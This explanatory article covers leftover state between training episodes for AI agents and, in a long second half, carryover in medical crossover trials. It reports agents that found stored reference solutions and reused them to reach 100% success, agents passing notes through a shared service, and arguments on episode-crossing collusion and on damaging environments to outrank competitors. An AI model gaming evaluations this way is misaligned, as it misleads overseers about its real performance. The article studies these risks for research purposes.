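Persistence can also teach an agent to depend on accidents of its training environment. For example, it may learn to skip installing a package that is nearly always there. Beechey and colleagues still use periodic hard resets, partly because of this risk.

Training without frequent resets can make a robot's policy more robust to changes in starting position. Sharma and colleagues tested policies that had learned to move a mug around a table, starting them from positions all over the table. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two trained without them lost 2% and 14.3%. But this was one of the few tasks that methods without frequent resets could solve. On a harder task, inserting a peg, none of these methods scored above 0.02 out of 1, while training with frequent resets scored 1.

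Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage on crowded scenes unlike those at the start of training. Their two models succeeded on overlapping objects 59.3% and 64.3% of the time after training with a reset every four tasks, compared with 55.4% and 55.2% after training with a reset every task. The gap was wider when the models did several tasks in a row. On the second task of a familiar sequence, they succeeded 40% and 33% of the time, compared with 26% and 18%. These results support using fewer resets, rather than none, because the scene was still reset every four tasks and the arm returned to its usual position after each task.

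In both studies, leftover state added variety because each episode scattered the objects differently. A package present in 95% of sandboxes adds almost no variety. A trainer can also get variety with resets, by starting episodes from many different states. Co-Reyes and colleagues got their best results by combining a changing environment with resets.

Seq-RL tested this more directly for software agents by training a model with a long history and then running the same tests without one. The model's scores in fresh sessions were slightly higher than before training on all three test sets, so it had not become dependent on the history. The training was also varied, drawing on about 1,600 different saved sessions. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that a poor choice of training tasks can build unwanted assumptions into a model.

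What an agent carries forward can still be harmful. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, agents reused a way of finding the reference solutions. None of these experiments left the same useful item in place throughout training and then removed it for the test, as in the case of the agent that never learned to install its package.

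## Whether agents learn to use what earlier episodes left behind

An agent that skips installing a package because it was nearly always already installed during training has learned a habit from leftover state. The three views of resetting differ on how far such learning goes. If carryover is passive noise, rare leftovers stay rare, and reusing environments after checking them keeps the damage small. If training teaches agents to look for leftovers or to leave more of them, a rare fault can become more common during a run, which strengthens the case for full resets. Supporters of training without resets want agents to use what they inherit, provided it is accurate and the task allows it.

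Ordinary training treats using leftovers differently from leaving them. An agent that finds an old solution file and copies it receives the reward in the same episode. Suppose that one sandbox in fifty still holds such a file, that the time spent looking for it lowers expected reward by 0.01, and that finding it raises the chance of passing from 0.2 to 1. Looking then gains 0.02 × 0.8 − 0.01, or 0.006, on average. The gain is small, but a policy-gradient trainer will reinforce the search if the agent ever tries it. Looking raises expected reward here whenever more than 1.25% of sandboxes contain a solution.

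An agent that leaves a solution file for its successors gets no reward for it in its own episode. Most published experiments on cross-episode incentives concern actions like this, which benefit only later episodes.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues study auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learner changes the distribution of its own future inputs. Carryover that an agent causes is one example. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

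In a shared sandbox, an agent has an incentive to leave solution files if the rewards of later episodes are counted. A trainer that credits each episode only with its own reward hides this incentive, but a change to the training algorithm can reveal it, even if the reward function stays the same.

Behaviour alone does not show whether an incentive is hidden. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or data, or by chance. It may also act as if it were pursuing an incentive when there is none, as when an agent saves a file for its own use and does not delete it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

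### A prediction test

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The noise in the first number always has a variance of 1. The noise in the second has a variance of σ², but it disappears for the next round if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number. The learner can therefore accept a worse score now to make the next round easier.

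Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes σ² from the next, so it lowers the long-run error whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, a learner that always predicts zero has a total expected squared error of 2 per round, and one that always predicts just over 0.5 has about 1.25.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, passes this test. For a prediction ŷ and a target y, the gradient of the squared error is 2(ŷ − y), which averages 2ŷ because the target averages zero. On average, each update therefore pulls the prediction back towards zero. The gradient is calculated with the current targets held fixed, so it leaves out the benefit in the next round.

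Population-based training often fails the unit tests. This method trains many learners in parallel and, every few steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It copies both the parameters and settings such as the learning rate, then randomly changes the settings. In the unit tests, the ranking used only each learner's performance on the last step before each replacement. A learner that has been predicting more than 0.5 reaches that step with the noise already gone, so it scores well and gets copied.

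### Cooperation with a past self

In the reinforcement-learning test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, and the learner cannot observe its previous move. The discount factor is zero, so training credits each move only with its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues count a learner as failing if it cooperates more often than it defects.

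Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always passed the test. With population-based training added, agents in large populations often failed, and shorter intervals between selections made failure more likely. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives the algorithm more chances to copy it.

Failure occurred even when selection followed every round, so looking at rewards over a longer period cannot fully explain it. The other cause is a correlation between a learner's policy and the state it starts from. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p earns (p − 1)/2 per round on average, which is −0.05 for p = 0.9 and −0.45 for p = 0.1. The more cooperative learner looks better in any one round because its own earlier moves have usually left it in a favourable state. A policy gradient compares two actions from the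 same starting state, whereas population-based training compares whole learners, each starting from the state its own past behaviour produced.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners, no gradient training and selection after every round. All five cooperate until learner 1 switches to defection. They work through two rounds and describe the result as a repeating cycle. Continuing with the same rule, and breaking ties arbitrarily, gives this sequence:

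| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Replacement after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 2 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 3 (no change) |
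| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 3 |

Defection spreads once, while the new defector still benefits from its predecessor's cooperation, and then dies out.

Two control experiments separated the possible causes of cooperation. In one, the researchers replaced the selection step with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the longer period causes it. The other control was the Q-learning experiment described earlier, which had no outer layer and so did not optimize over a longer period. Some agents still settled into cooperation, because the method averages rewards by action.

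### A news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. Showing a user an article on a topic also makes users of that type more interested in the topic. The network is trained only to predict clicks, but its predictions can improve if its audience becomes more uniform.

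The researchers ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, with and without selection on accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user.

Some of this change would happen whatever the recommender learned, because the simulation makes users react to every article. A more accurate recommender might also change its audience more as a side effect, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The extra change at high accuracy is the evidence that selection revealed an incentive. It appeared only when the simulation started with a roughly even mix of users and the audience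 changed faster than individual interests did.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in an equal number of copies of the environment and move to a different copy after every step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps in the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that cooperates then gets less reward, while another learner gets the benefit.

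In both unit tests, context swapping brought behaviour close to that of learners trained without selection. With swapping, Q-learning did not settle into cooperation in any run. The main exception was population-based training with only ten learners and selection after every round, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. The paper does not explain this. One possible reason is that copying soon fills a small population with near-identical learners, so a learner often inherits its copy of the environment from a duplicate of itself.

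Context swapping did not work in the recommender. With selection, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the news service started with the same users but drifted apart, so swapping kept giving each recommender an audience that needed different predictions. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for environments like this.

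For coding agents, context swapping would mean passing each used sandbox to a different model's training run. The next agent could still earn a reward by copying an old solution file left in the sandbox, so swapping addresses the incentive to leave things behind but not the incentive to use them.

Moving learners between environments could also create an incentive to do damage. Krueger and colleagues explain that the method works because a learner that helps another raises the other's ranking relative to its own. By the same reasoning, a learner that damages the environment before moving on lowers a competitor's ranking and improves its own. Their tests could not distinguish this incentive from short-sightedness, because defection is both the better move for the current round and the harmful one. A group baseline creates the same incentive when rollouts in a group share a sandbox.

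### When the labelled episode is not the rewarded one

These results mean that the trainer's labeled episode length does not determine which consequences training rewards. In *Two concepts of an "episode" (Section 2.2.1 of "Scheming AIs")* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as one game of chess, that the trainer rewards at the end. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions.

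In ordinary language-model training, a model has reason to prepare for later tokens even if we call each token prediction a separate episode. The standard architecture lets later predictions draw on computations made for earlier tokens, and training rewards the model for making those computations useful.

Carlsmith was unsure that policy gradients are as short-sighted as the unit test suggests. The doubt concerns an agent that each day either takes 1 for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. On a good day, when yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 10 if it gives and 11 if it takes. On a bad day, when yesterday's agent took, it gets 0 if it gives and 1 if it takes. If the agent cannot tell which kind of day it is, its reward on a good day is higher than it expected, so the update might reinforce whatever policy leads to good days.

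A short calculation resolves this for the simplest case. Suppose good and bad days are equally common and the agent chooses each action half the time, so the average reward is 5.5. The advantages are then:

| | Good day | Bad day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | +4.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| Taking | +5.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

A single good day reinforces giving, as Carlsmith suspected, but bad days discourage it more. This result holds as long as the agent chooses its action independently each day, so that both actions are equally likely to follow a day of giving. It fails for methods that compare whole learners, because a learner that gives more often has more good days.

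Real training also involves selection beyond gradient descent. In Carlsmith's toy example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the trainer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. If agents can sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last, this favours agents that do. Researchers also add some selection when they try several training methods and keep the most successful, although Carlsmith expects this to be weak compared with gradient descent. By the same reasoning, a team that gives each of several training runs its own long-lived sandboxes and keeps the run with the highest final score would slightly favour runs whose agents leave useful files.

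### From unit tests to language models

The learners in the unit tests had one or two adjustable numbers, and Carlsmith's discussion relies on the original runs. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a follow-up post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, proposes a way to repeat the prisoner's dilemma test with a language model but gives no results.

The test is hard to apply to a pretrained language model because it judges training algorithms, and the model already has behaviour learned elsewhere. If a prompt describes the game and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating cooperative people in its training text, and different wording might change the answer. The post's author prefers to fine-tune the model on the game, rewarding only the current round. If the model still learned to cooperate, that would be more worrying, and the author would treat it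 as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. But the original paper is probably in the model's training data, so a capable model might recognise the test.

*Open Problems with Myopia* explains how such a model could give up reward to benefit other episodes even if training never rewarded it for doing so. In its example, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode but takes 10 from the next. Training that rewards only the current episode should teach the agent to press. But the agent might reason that its predecessor thought in exactly the same way. It then gets −9 if both press and 0 if both refrain, so it refrains. The post therefore argues that short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted reasoning.

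Training would work against this reasoning. An agent that refrains earns 1 less than one that presses, whatever its predecessor did, so a policy gradient favours pressing. A comment on the post makes this point and adds that selection among whole policies might favour collusion instead. The argument from similar reasoning therefore matters most for behaviour that a model brings to training or that training rarely tests.

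### What language-model agents have done with leftovers

Froger and colleagues saw the clearest case of exploitation in a pilot run of their coding test. They excluded the run from their results because the container was misconfigured. Agents that kept their session between tasks learned from early tasks where the reference answers were stored, and they reached 100% success by the third task. This never happened when each task started fresh, because every reset erased what the agent had discovered.

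The pilot was an evaluation, so the models' parameters did not change, and deleting the session would have removed what the agents had learned. The run shows that agents can find a flaw in one task and use it in the next, but not that training taught them to do this. If the same thing happened during training, each success would reinforce the actions that led to it, and the parameters could come to encode the habit. A later reset would then remove what the agents had discovered, but not their tendency to search for other flaws.

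In the main experiments, agents also immediately used what they inherited. On the personal-assistant tasks, models used fewer turns and tokens by the second task of a session, again with fixed parameters.

The training experiments provide better evidence of learning. On training tasks that followed a long saved history, training raised the average score of Froger and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model from 0.232 to 0.443. On the same tasks in fresh sessions, ordinary training raised it only from 0.537 to 0.555. One version of the method trained on a single task after each history. Since no later task followed, the improvement must have come from learning to cope with an inherited session rather than learning to leave useful things behind. Coping includes ignoring bad material as well as using good material.

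The model trained with Seq-RL also did better on MemoryArena, a separate test in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. Its success rate on formal physics problems rose from 35% to 55%, while ordinary single-task training lowered it to 25%. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a model learned to use earlier work. But the earlier sessions appear in the model's conversation, so the result does not show that the model would search a sandbox for leftover files.

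The evidence that training teaches agents to leave useful things behind is thinner. Seq-RL's reward includes the results of later tasks, but removing that part lowered scores only slightly, with overlapping intervals. After training, the model ran Python code in 96.1% of search tasks in continuous sessions, up from 67.0%, and such scripts can stay on disk for later tasks. But the share also rose from 33.6% to 80.3% in fresh sessions, where there was no later task to help, so the scripts may simply have helped with the current task. Chen and colleagues' frozen-lake game gives better evidence, because the model had to write hints for its own later attempts and training gave those attempts equal weight. Both methods deliberately reward helping later tasks, so neither shows that an ordinary episodic trainer would teach this by accident.

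OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training found and used notes other agents had left in a shared service, and that this sharing became more frequent over a training run. OpenAI believes the sharing began as a generalisation from training in which agents were meant to work together.

Learning would make agents use leftover notes more often over a run, but other causes could too. Notes may accumulate, giving later agents more to find even if their habits have not changed. A model that gets better at exploring computers in general will also find more notes. Even if training did reinforce the use of notes, agents could have been learning to use them for their current task, without any incentive to help later episodes.

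### An experiment to separate learning from use

No published experiment on language-model agents separates these explanations. The simplest test needs no new training. The experimenter saves the model and the contents of the environment at the start and end of a run, then tests all four combinations of model and environment. Suppose agents used old notes in 2% of episodes at the start and 10% at the end. If the early model also uses them in 10% of episodes in the late environment, the accumulation of notes can explain the increase without any change in the model's tendency to use them. If the late model uses them more often than the early one in the same environment, training has increased that tendency.

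That check cannot tell whether the leftovers caused the change, since ordinary training might have produced the same skill. To find out, the experimenter would train the same starting model on the same tasks under three arrangements:

| After each episode | Agents encounter leftovers | A run inherits its own leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reset | No | No |
| Sandbox passes to another run | Yes | No |
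| Sandbox stays in the same run | Yes | Yes |

Rollouts in the same group would never share a sandbox, so that the group baseline could not penalise a rollout for helping the others or reward it for harming them. After training, each model would work in newly built sandboxes, half of them containing a planted clue to the task. The experimenter would record how often each model looked for and used the clue, and how often it left behind something useful that its own task did not need.

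If agents use the clue more after either kind of training with leftovers than after training with hard resets, that would show that encountering leftovers teaches agents to exploit them. If models whose runs inherited their own leftovers leave behind more useful material than models whose sandboxes went to other runs, that would show that training had rewarded effects across episodes. Policy-gradient theory predicts the difference in clue use wherever leftovers raise rewards often enough. It predicts no difference in what models leave behind if the baseline is independent of the agent's actions.

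Episodes within a run share one model, so each training run counts as a single observation. If the difference were in the same direction in all six matched sets of runs, a two-sided test would give p = 0.031.

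## What crossover trials established about carryover

Medical statisticians have studied carryover for decades in crossover trials, where each patient receives two treatments in turn. If one treatment's effects carry over more than the other's, the usual treatment comparison is off by half the difference in carryover, and researchers can seldom detect the error from the trial's own data. After a long dispute, reporting guidelines now recommend designing trials to prevent carryover instead of testing for it afterwards.

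### The two-period model

In the standard design, AB/BA, researchers randomly assign patients to two groups. One group receives treatment A and then B, and the other receives B and then A. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, reviews the usual model, in which each expected result is a sum of separate effects:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 1 minus period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
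| A then B | μ + π₁ + τ_A | μ + π₂ + τ_B + λ_A | (π₁ − π₂) + τ − λ_A |
| B then A | μ + π₁ + τ_B | μ + π₂ + τ_A + λ_B | (π₁ − π₂) − τ − λ_B |

Here μ is the overall average, π₁ and π₂ are the effects of the two periods, and τ_A and τ_B are the effects of the treatments. λ_A and λ_B are the carryover effects that A and B leave in the second period. The trial is meant to measure τ = τ_A − τ_B, the true difference between the treatments. The difference in carryover is λ = λ_A − λ_B.

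To estimate τ, the analyst subtracts each patient's second result from the first, averages these differences within each group, and takes half the gap between the two averages:

$$\tfrac12\Big\{\big[(\pi_1-\pi_2)+\tau-\lambda_A\big]-\big[(\pi_1-\pi_2)-\tau-\lambda_B\big]\Big\}=\tau-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The period effect is the same in both groups, so it cancels. Carryover also cancels if A and B leave the same amount behind.

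Suppose A raises a score by 2 points more than B, A's effect carries 1 point into the next period while B's carries none, and everyone scores 1 point higher in the second period for unrelated reasons. If patients on B average 10 in the first period, the AB group averages 12 and then 12, and the BA group averages 10 and then 13. Subtracting the second period from the first gives differences of 0 and −3, and the estimate is half the gap between them, 1.5 instead of 2. Adding 5 points to every second-period score changes the differences to −5 and −8, but the estimate is still 1.5.

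The error is half of λ because only the second period contains carryover. A beats B by 2 points in the first period and by 1 point in the second, and the usual estimate averages the two. *A Comparison of Four Methods for the Analysis of N-of-1 Trials* found the same fraction in simulations of trials where a single patient switches repeatedly between treatments. With 20% carryover, two standard methods gave estimates off by 10%.

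Carryover usually makes a treatment look weaker than it is, because a good drug that lingers improves the results of whatever follows it. If stopping the drug made patients temporarily worse, carryover would make the drug look stronger than it is.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the cancellation holds if the average carryover is equal in the two groups, even if carryover varies from person to person. They also warn that if the groups differ in size, averaging everyone's A-minus-B difference doesn't remove the period effect. The analyst has to average within each group first and then weight the two groups equally.

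Researchers accept the risk of carryover because comparing patients with themselves is much more precise than comparing them with each other. Bland's *Cross-over trials* gives the example of an early trial that compared pronethalol, a drug for angina, with placebo in 12 patients. One patient had over 300 attacks on each treatment, and another had two on placebo and none on the drug. Comparing the two sets of counts as if they came from different people gives P = 0.4, which is no evidence of an effect. But 11 of the 12 patients had fewer attacks on the drug, and a test that pairs each patient's counts gives P = 0.006.

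### Why the trial rarely detects its own carryover

The model also provides a test for carryover. Each patient receives both treatments and goes through both periods, so the expected total of a patient's two results is the same in each group except for the carryover:

$$\text{AB total}-\text{BA total}=\lambda_A-\lambda_B=\lambda$$

In the example above, the totals are 24 and 23, which correctly gives a difference of 1. In a real trial, this difference is harder to detect because patients vary a great deal. Subtracting a patient's two results removes whatever makes that patient generally better or worse than others, but adding them doubles it.

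Koner gives the variance of each estimate. Let σ_s² be the variance between patients, σ² the variance between repeated measurements of one patient, and n the number of patients in each group. The last column applies these formulas to groups of 12, with the standard deviation of a single measurement set to 1 and a correlation of 0.7 between a patient's two results.

| Estimate | Quantity estimated | Variance | Standard error in the example |
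|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (within patients) | τ − λ/2 | σ²/n | 0.16 |
| First period only | τ | 2(σ_s² + σ²)/n | 0.41 |
| Difference in totals | λ | 4(2σ_s² + σ²)/n | 0.75 |

The carryover estimate is nearly five times as uncertain as the usual treatment estimate. If λ is 0.63, carryover shifts the treatment estimate by 0.32, twice its standard error. The test on totals would detect carryover of that size only about 22% of the time, even at a lenient 10% significance level.

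Bland shows this with a trial of nicardipine, a drug for Raynaud's phenomenon, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers. Twenty patients counted their attacks over two weeks on the drug and two weeks on placebo:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Placebo minus drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug first | 24.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Placebo first | 34.3 | 22.3 | 12.0 |

The drug seems to have kept working after patients switched to placebo, but the test for carryover gives P = 0.5. Patients' average attack counts differed between the groups by 3.8, with a standard error of 6.2.

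Larger samples make carryover easier to detect, but they also reduce the need for a crossover design. Liu and Zhang reanalysed a survey experiment in which 453 people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, on a three-point scale. With 80% power, an analysis of the first answers alone could detect a treatment effect of 0.20 points, while the carryover test could detect only a gap of 0.34 or more. When they created artificial carryover by subtracting 0.20 points from one group's second answers, the test still did not detect it.

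If people's answers in the two periods are not negatively correlated and the carryover gap is no larger than the treatment effect, the carryover test provably has less power than a first-period test of the treatment. A study large enough for a reliable carryover test could therefore have measured the treatment effect from the first period alone.

A significant result is also hard to interpret. According to Koner, the four averages in an AB/BA trial allow only three independent comparisons. The treatment and the period each use one, leaving one for everything else. Carryover therefore looks the same as a treatment that works better in one period than in the other. Bland gives a possible example from a trial of a homeopathic preparation for mental fatigue, where the maximum test score was 108. If practice brought nearly everyone close to the maximum by the second period, a treatment could show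 a benefit in the first period and none in the second, even if nothing carried over.

### Washout and its limits

If the data cannot reveal carryover reliably, researchers have to prevent it. For drugs, they usually set the length of the washout in half-lives. A half-life is the time the body takes to remove half the drug, so the fraction left after h half-lives is (1/2)^h, which is 12.5% after three, about 3% after five and 0.8% after seven.

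Bland gives a minimum of three half-lives, citing the US Food and Drug Administration. The Lebanese Ministry of Public Health's *Guide for the Bioequivalence-Module 5*, which covers trials comparing two formulations of a drug, sets a normal minimum of five. The guide requires the drug to be undetectable in every participant's blood when the second period begins, which a laboratory can check. Waiting five half-lives is a way of planning to meet this requirement.

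A trial can also omit the gap between treatments if each treatment period is long enough. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, cite a trial that had no drug-free interval, for patients' safety. It gave each treatment for eight weeks and measured the outcome at the end of each period, when the previous drug should have left the body.

A half-life measures how quickly a drug leaves the body, but some of the drug's effects may last longer. Patients may change their habits in response to a treatment. Koner gives the example of patients who follow instructions differently in the second period because of what they received in the first. Sometimes researchers cannot ethically stop treatment. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) describes an HIV prevention trial that had no washout because withholding an effective preventive drug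 would have put participants at risk.

Learning doesn't wash out either. Penn State notes that in trials comparing two educational tests, people may permanently remember what they learned from the first. If one test teaches more than the other, a longer gap between the tests does not remove the bias.

Carryover is most extreme when the first treatment cures the patient, as surgery can, because the patient then can't show whether a second treatment works. Dwan and colleagues describe the same problem in fertility research, where a woman who becomes pregnant in the first period never receives the other treatment. Crossover trials are still common in that field despite criticism. The design suits stable, long-term conditions, such as asthma, and treatments that relieve symptoms for a limited time.

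### The dispute over testing first

In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a way to use the carryover test, now known as the two-stage procedure:

1. Compare the two groups' totals, using a 10% significance level to compensate for the test's low power.
2. If the difference is not significant, estimate the treatment effect from both periods in the usual way.
3. If it is significant, discard the second period and compare the groups on the first period alone, as in a parallel trial, where each patient receives only one treatment.

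The reasoning seemed sound because nothing can carry over into the first period. Hills and Armitage endorsed the procedure in 1979, and textbooks adopted it. In *Testing Times*, Senn (2020) recalls that the pharmaceutical company he joined in 1987 had a program that ran the tests, chose an analysis and printed a single P-value.

In 1989, Peter Freeman examined the error rate of the whole procedure instead of each test separately. A test at the 5% level should find a treatment effect in only 5% of trials where none exists. Freeman showed that the two-stage procedure has a higher error rate than this even without carryover, and a higher one still with it. He called the procedure "too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

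The fault is that the carryover test and the first-period comparison share much of the same data. The first-period estimate equals the usual estimate plus half the difference in totals. In the nicardipine trial, for example, the usual estimate is 6.5 fewer attacks, half the difference in totals is 3.8, and the first-period estimate is 10.3. Kabaila and Giri (2008), in *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, give the correlation between the first-period estimate and the carryover estimate as

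$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two results. If ρ is 0.7, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.92.

We can use this formula to calculate the false positive rate for a large trial with no treatment effect and no carryover. In 90% of such trials, the carryover test is not significant and the analyst uses the usual treatment test. That test is independent of the carryover test and gives a false positive 5% of the time, which contributes 4.5 percentage points. In the other 10%, the analyst switches to the first-period test. With ρ at 0.7, this test is significant in about 43% of these cases and adds 4.3 points, compared with 0.5 if it were also independent of the carryover test. The overall rate is then about 8.8%, and it ranges from 7.0% when ρ is zero to nearly 9.5% when ρ is close to 1.

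Senn's simulation supports this, using 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with ρ at 0.7 and no real effects of any kind. The two-stage procedure found a treatment effect in 91 trials. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period test was also significant.

Senn explains that the carryover test mostly detects unlucky randomisation. If one group contains sicker patients, its totals will be worse. This doesn't affect the usual analysis, which compares each patient with themselves. But when the totals differ significantly, the analyst abandons that analysis for the first-period comparison, which includes the whole imbalance.

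The procedure also fails when carryover is present, because the test often misses it and the analyst then uses the biased estimate. Liu and Zhang calculated that, in a trial like the welfare survey, the procedure's 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect 92.4% of the time with no carryover gap, but only 43.3% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points.

A larger sample at first makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Eventually the test becomes powerful enough that the analyst discards the second period almost every time. The intervals are then accurate again, but they use only half the data.

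### Relying on design instead

Senn later found a correction that keeps the error rate at or below 5%. The analyst runs the first-period test at the 0.5% level instead of the 5% level, so it adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the 4.5 from the usual analysis. The stricter level makes the first-period test much less likely to detect a real effect, and Senn still advises against the procedure.

Senn mainly argues that a non-significant test is no reason to assume carryover is absent. He says researchers should instead use what they know about the drug and the disease to choose a long enough washout. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he concludes that adequate washout is the only defence against carryover. If a completed trial appears to have carryover and its estimate matters, he recommends repeating the trial with a better washout.

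Bland is persuaded but still recommends looking at the data. He thinks carryover is plausible in the nicardipine trial even though the test for it was not significant, so he considers the estimate of 6.5 attacks too low. But he accepts the usual test (P = 0.045) as evidence that the drug works, because a treatment with no effect would have nothing to carry over.

That argument depends on whether carryover can differ when the treatments' direct effects are the same. It cannot if both treatments are inert, but two painkillers might relieve pain equally well while one stays in the body longer. The usual test could then show a difference in how well the drugs work when they differ only in how long they last. Freeman's analysis allowed for this possibility. Willan and Pater argued that it is unlikely in a trial that compares a drug with a placebo.

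Freeman preferred a Bayesian method that Andrew Grieve published in 1985, which combines the data with prior beliefs about carryover. In a comment on Senn's post, Grieve now calls the method flawed because it treats the size of the carryover as unrelated to the size of the treatment effect. In practice, carryover is very unlikely to be larger than the treatment effect.

Willan and Pater had already calculated how much carryover would be needed to make a crossover trial the worse choice, in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986). Carryover shrinks the effect that the usual analysis measures, from τ to τ − λ/2, but that analysis also has a smaller standard error. Dividing each expected estimate by its standard error shows that the usual analysis is more likely to detect the treatment effect than the first period alone, provided that

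$$\frac{\lambda}{\tau}<2-\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ at 0.5, the difference in carryover would have to be as large as the treatment effect before the first-period analysis did better. With ρ at 0.7, it would have to be 1.23 times the treatment effect. Willan and Pater concluded that this much carryover is unlikely in many situations.

A researcher who wants to know whether a drug works can tolerate more carryover than one who needs to know how well it works. When λ equals τ, for example, the usual estimate is on average only half the true effect.

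Kabaila and Giri reached a less favourable conclusion by requiring a 95% confidence interval that uses a prior belief that carryover is absent but remains valid however large the carryover is. When the variance between patients equals the variance within them, this interval is about 8% shorter on average than an interval based on first-period data alone if there is no differential carryover, and up to 6% longer if there is. With this analysis, a parallel trial with the same number of measurements, and so twice as many patients, does better unless the variance between patients is more than about 11.6 times the variance within them. A crossover design therefore makes sense mainly when researchers already have good reason to expect little differential carryover.

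### Current guidance and practice

The reporting guideline for crossover trials, which Dwan and colleagues published in 2019, follows this reasoning. It does not recommend testing for carryover. Because a two-period trial can neither detect carryover with enough power nor adjust for it, researchers have to assume that it is negligible and give a justification. The guideline also asks them to:

- explain why they chose a crossover design
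- report the number and length of the periods and of any washout
- show whether patients' condition had returned to its starting level before the second period
- give the results for each treatment in each period
- say so if they tested for carryover and then used only the first period.

Liu and Zhang also recommend reporting how large the carryover gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For example, if an estimate is six times its standard error, a gap 1.35 times the estimate would make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

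Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, notes that researchers were still using the two-stage procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* used a version with two carryover tests, and would have restricted the analysis to the first period if either test had indicated carryover.

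*Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 36 AB/BA trials and found no evidence that any had controlled for carryover. Only six gave any information suggesting that carryover was minimal. Two of these had a washout that seemed long enough, and the other four relied on a non-significant test result.

### More periods and balanced sequences

A third period can separate carryover from the treatment effect. Reed (2011), in *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design*, recommends giving one group ABB and the other BAA. The expected results, leaving out the overall average and the period effects, are:

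| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | τ_A | τ_B + λ_A | τ_B + λ_B |
| BAA | τ_B | τ_A + λ_B | τ_A + λ_A |

To estimate the treatment effect, the analyst doubles each patient's first result, subtracts the other two, and takes a quarter of the difference between the groups' averages. In each group, the subtracted results include one λ_A and one λ_B, so carryover cancels and the estimate is exactly τ.

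Carryover is just as easy to isolate. Each patient receives the same treatment in periods 2 and 3, so apart from the period effect, the two results differ only in which treatment came before. Half the difference between the groups in (period 2 − period 3) is exactly λ. (The formula Reed prints for carryover uses the first period as well, and does not fully remove the treatment effect.)

In the earlier example, if the third period has no period effect, the ABB group averages 12, 12 and 10, and the BAA group averages 10, 13 and 13. The treatment estimate is (2 − (−6))/4 = 2 and the carryover estimate is (2 − 0)/2 = 1, both of which are correct. The carryover estimate is based on differences within each patient, so with 12 patients per group its standard error is 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the test on totals.

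Reed points out that an extra period can be cheap, because much of a trial's cost goes into planning and recruitment. If many patients drop out before the third period, the first two still form an ordinary AB/BA trial. Another solution, Balaam's design, keeps two periods but adds groups that receive AA and BB. It can estimate the treatment effect despite carryover, but is inefficient when there is no carryover, because half the groups never switch treatments.

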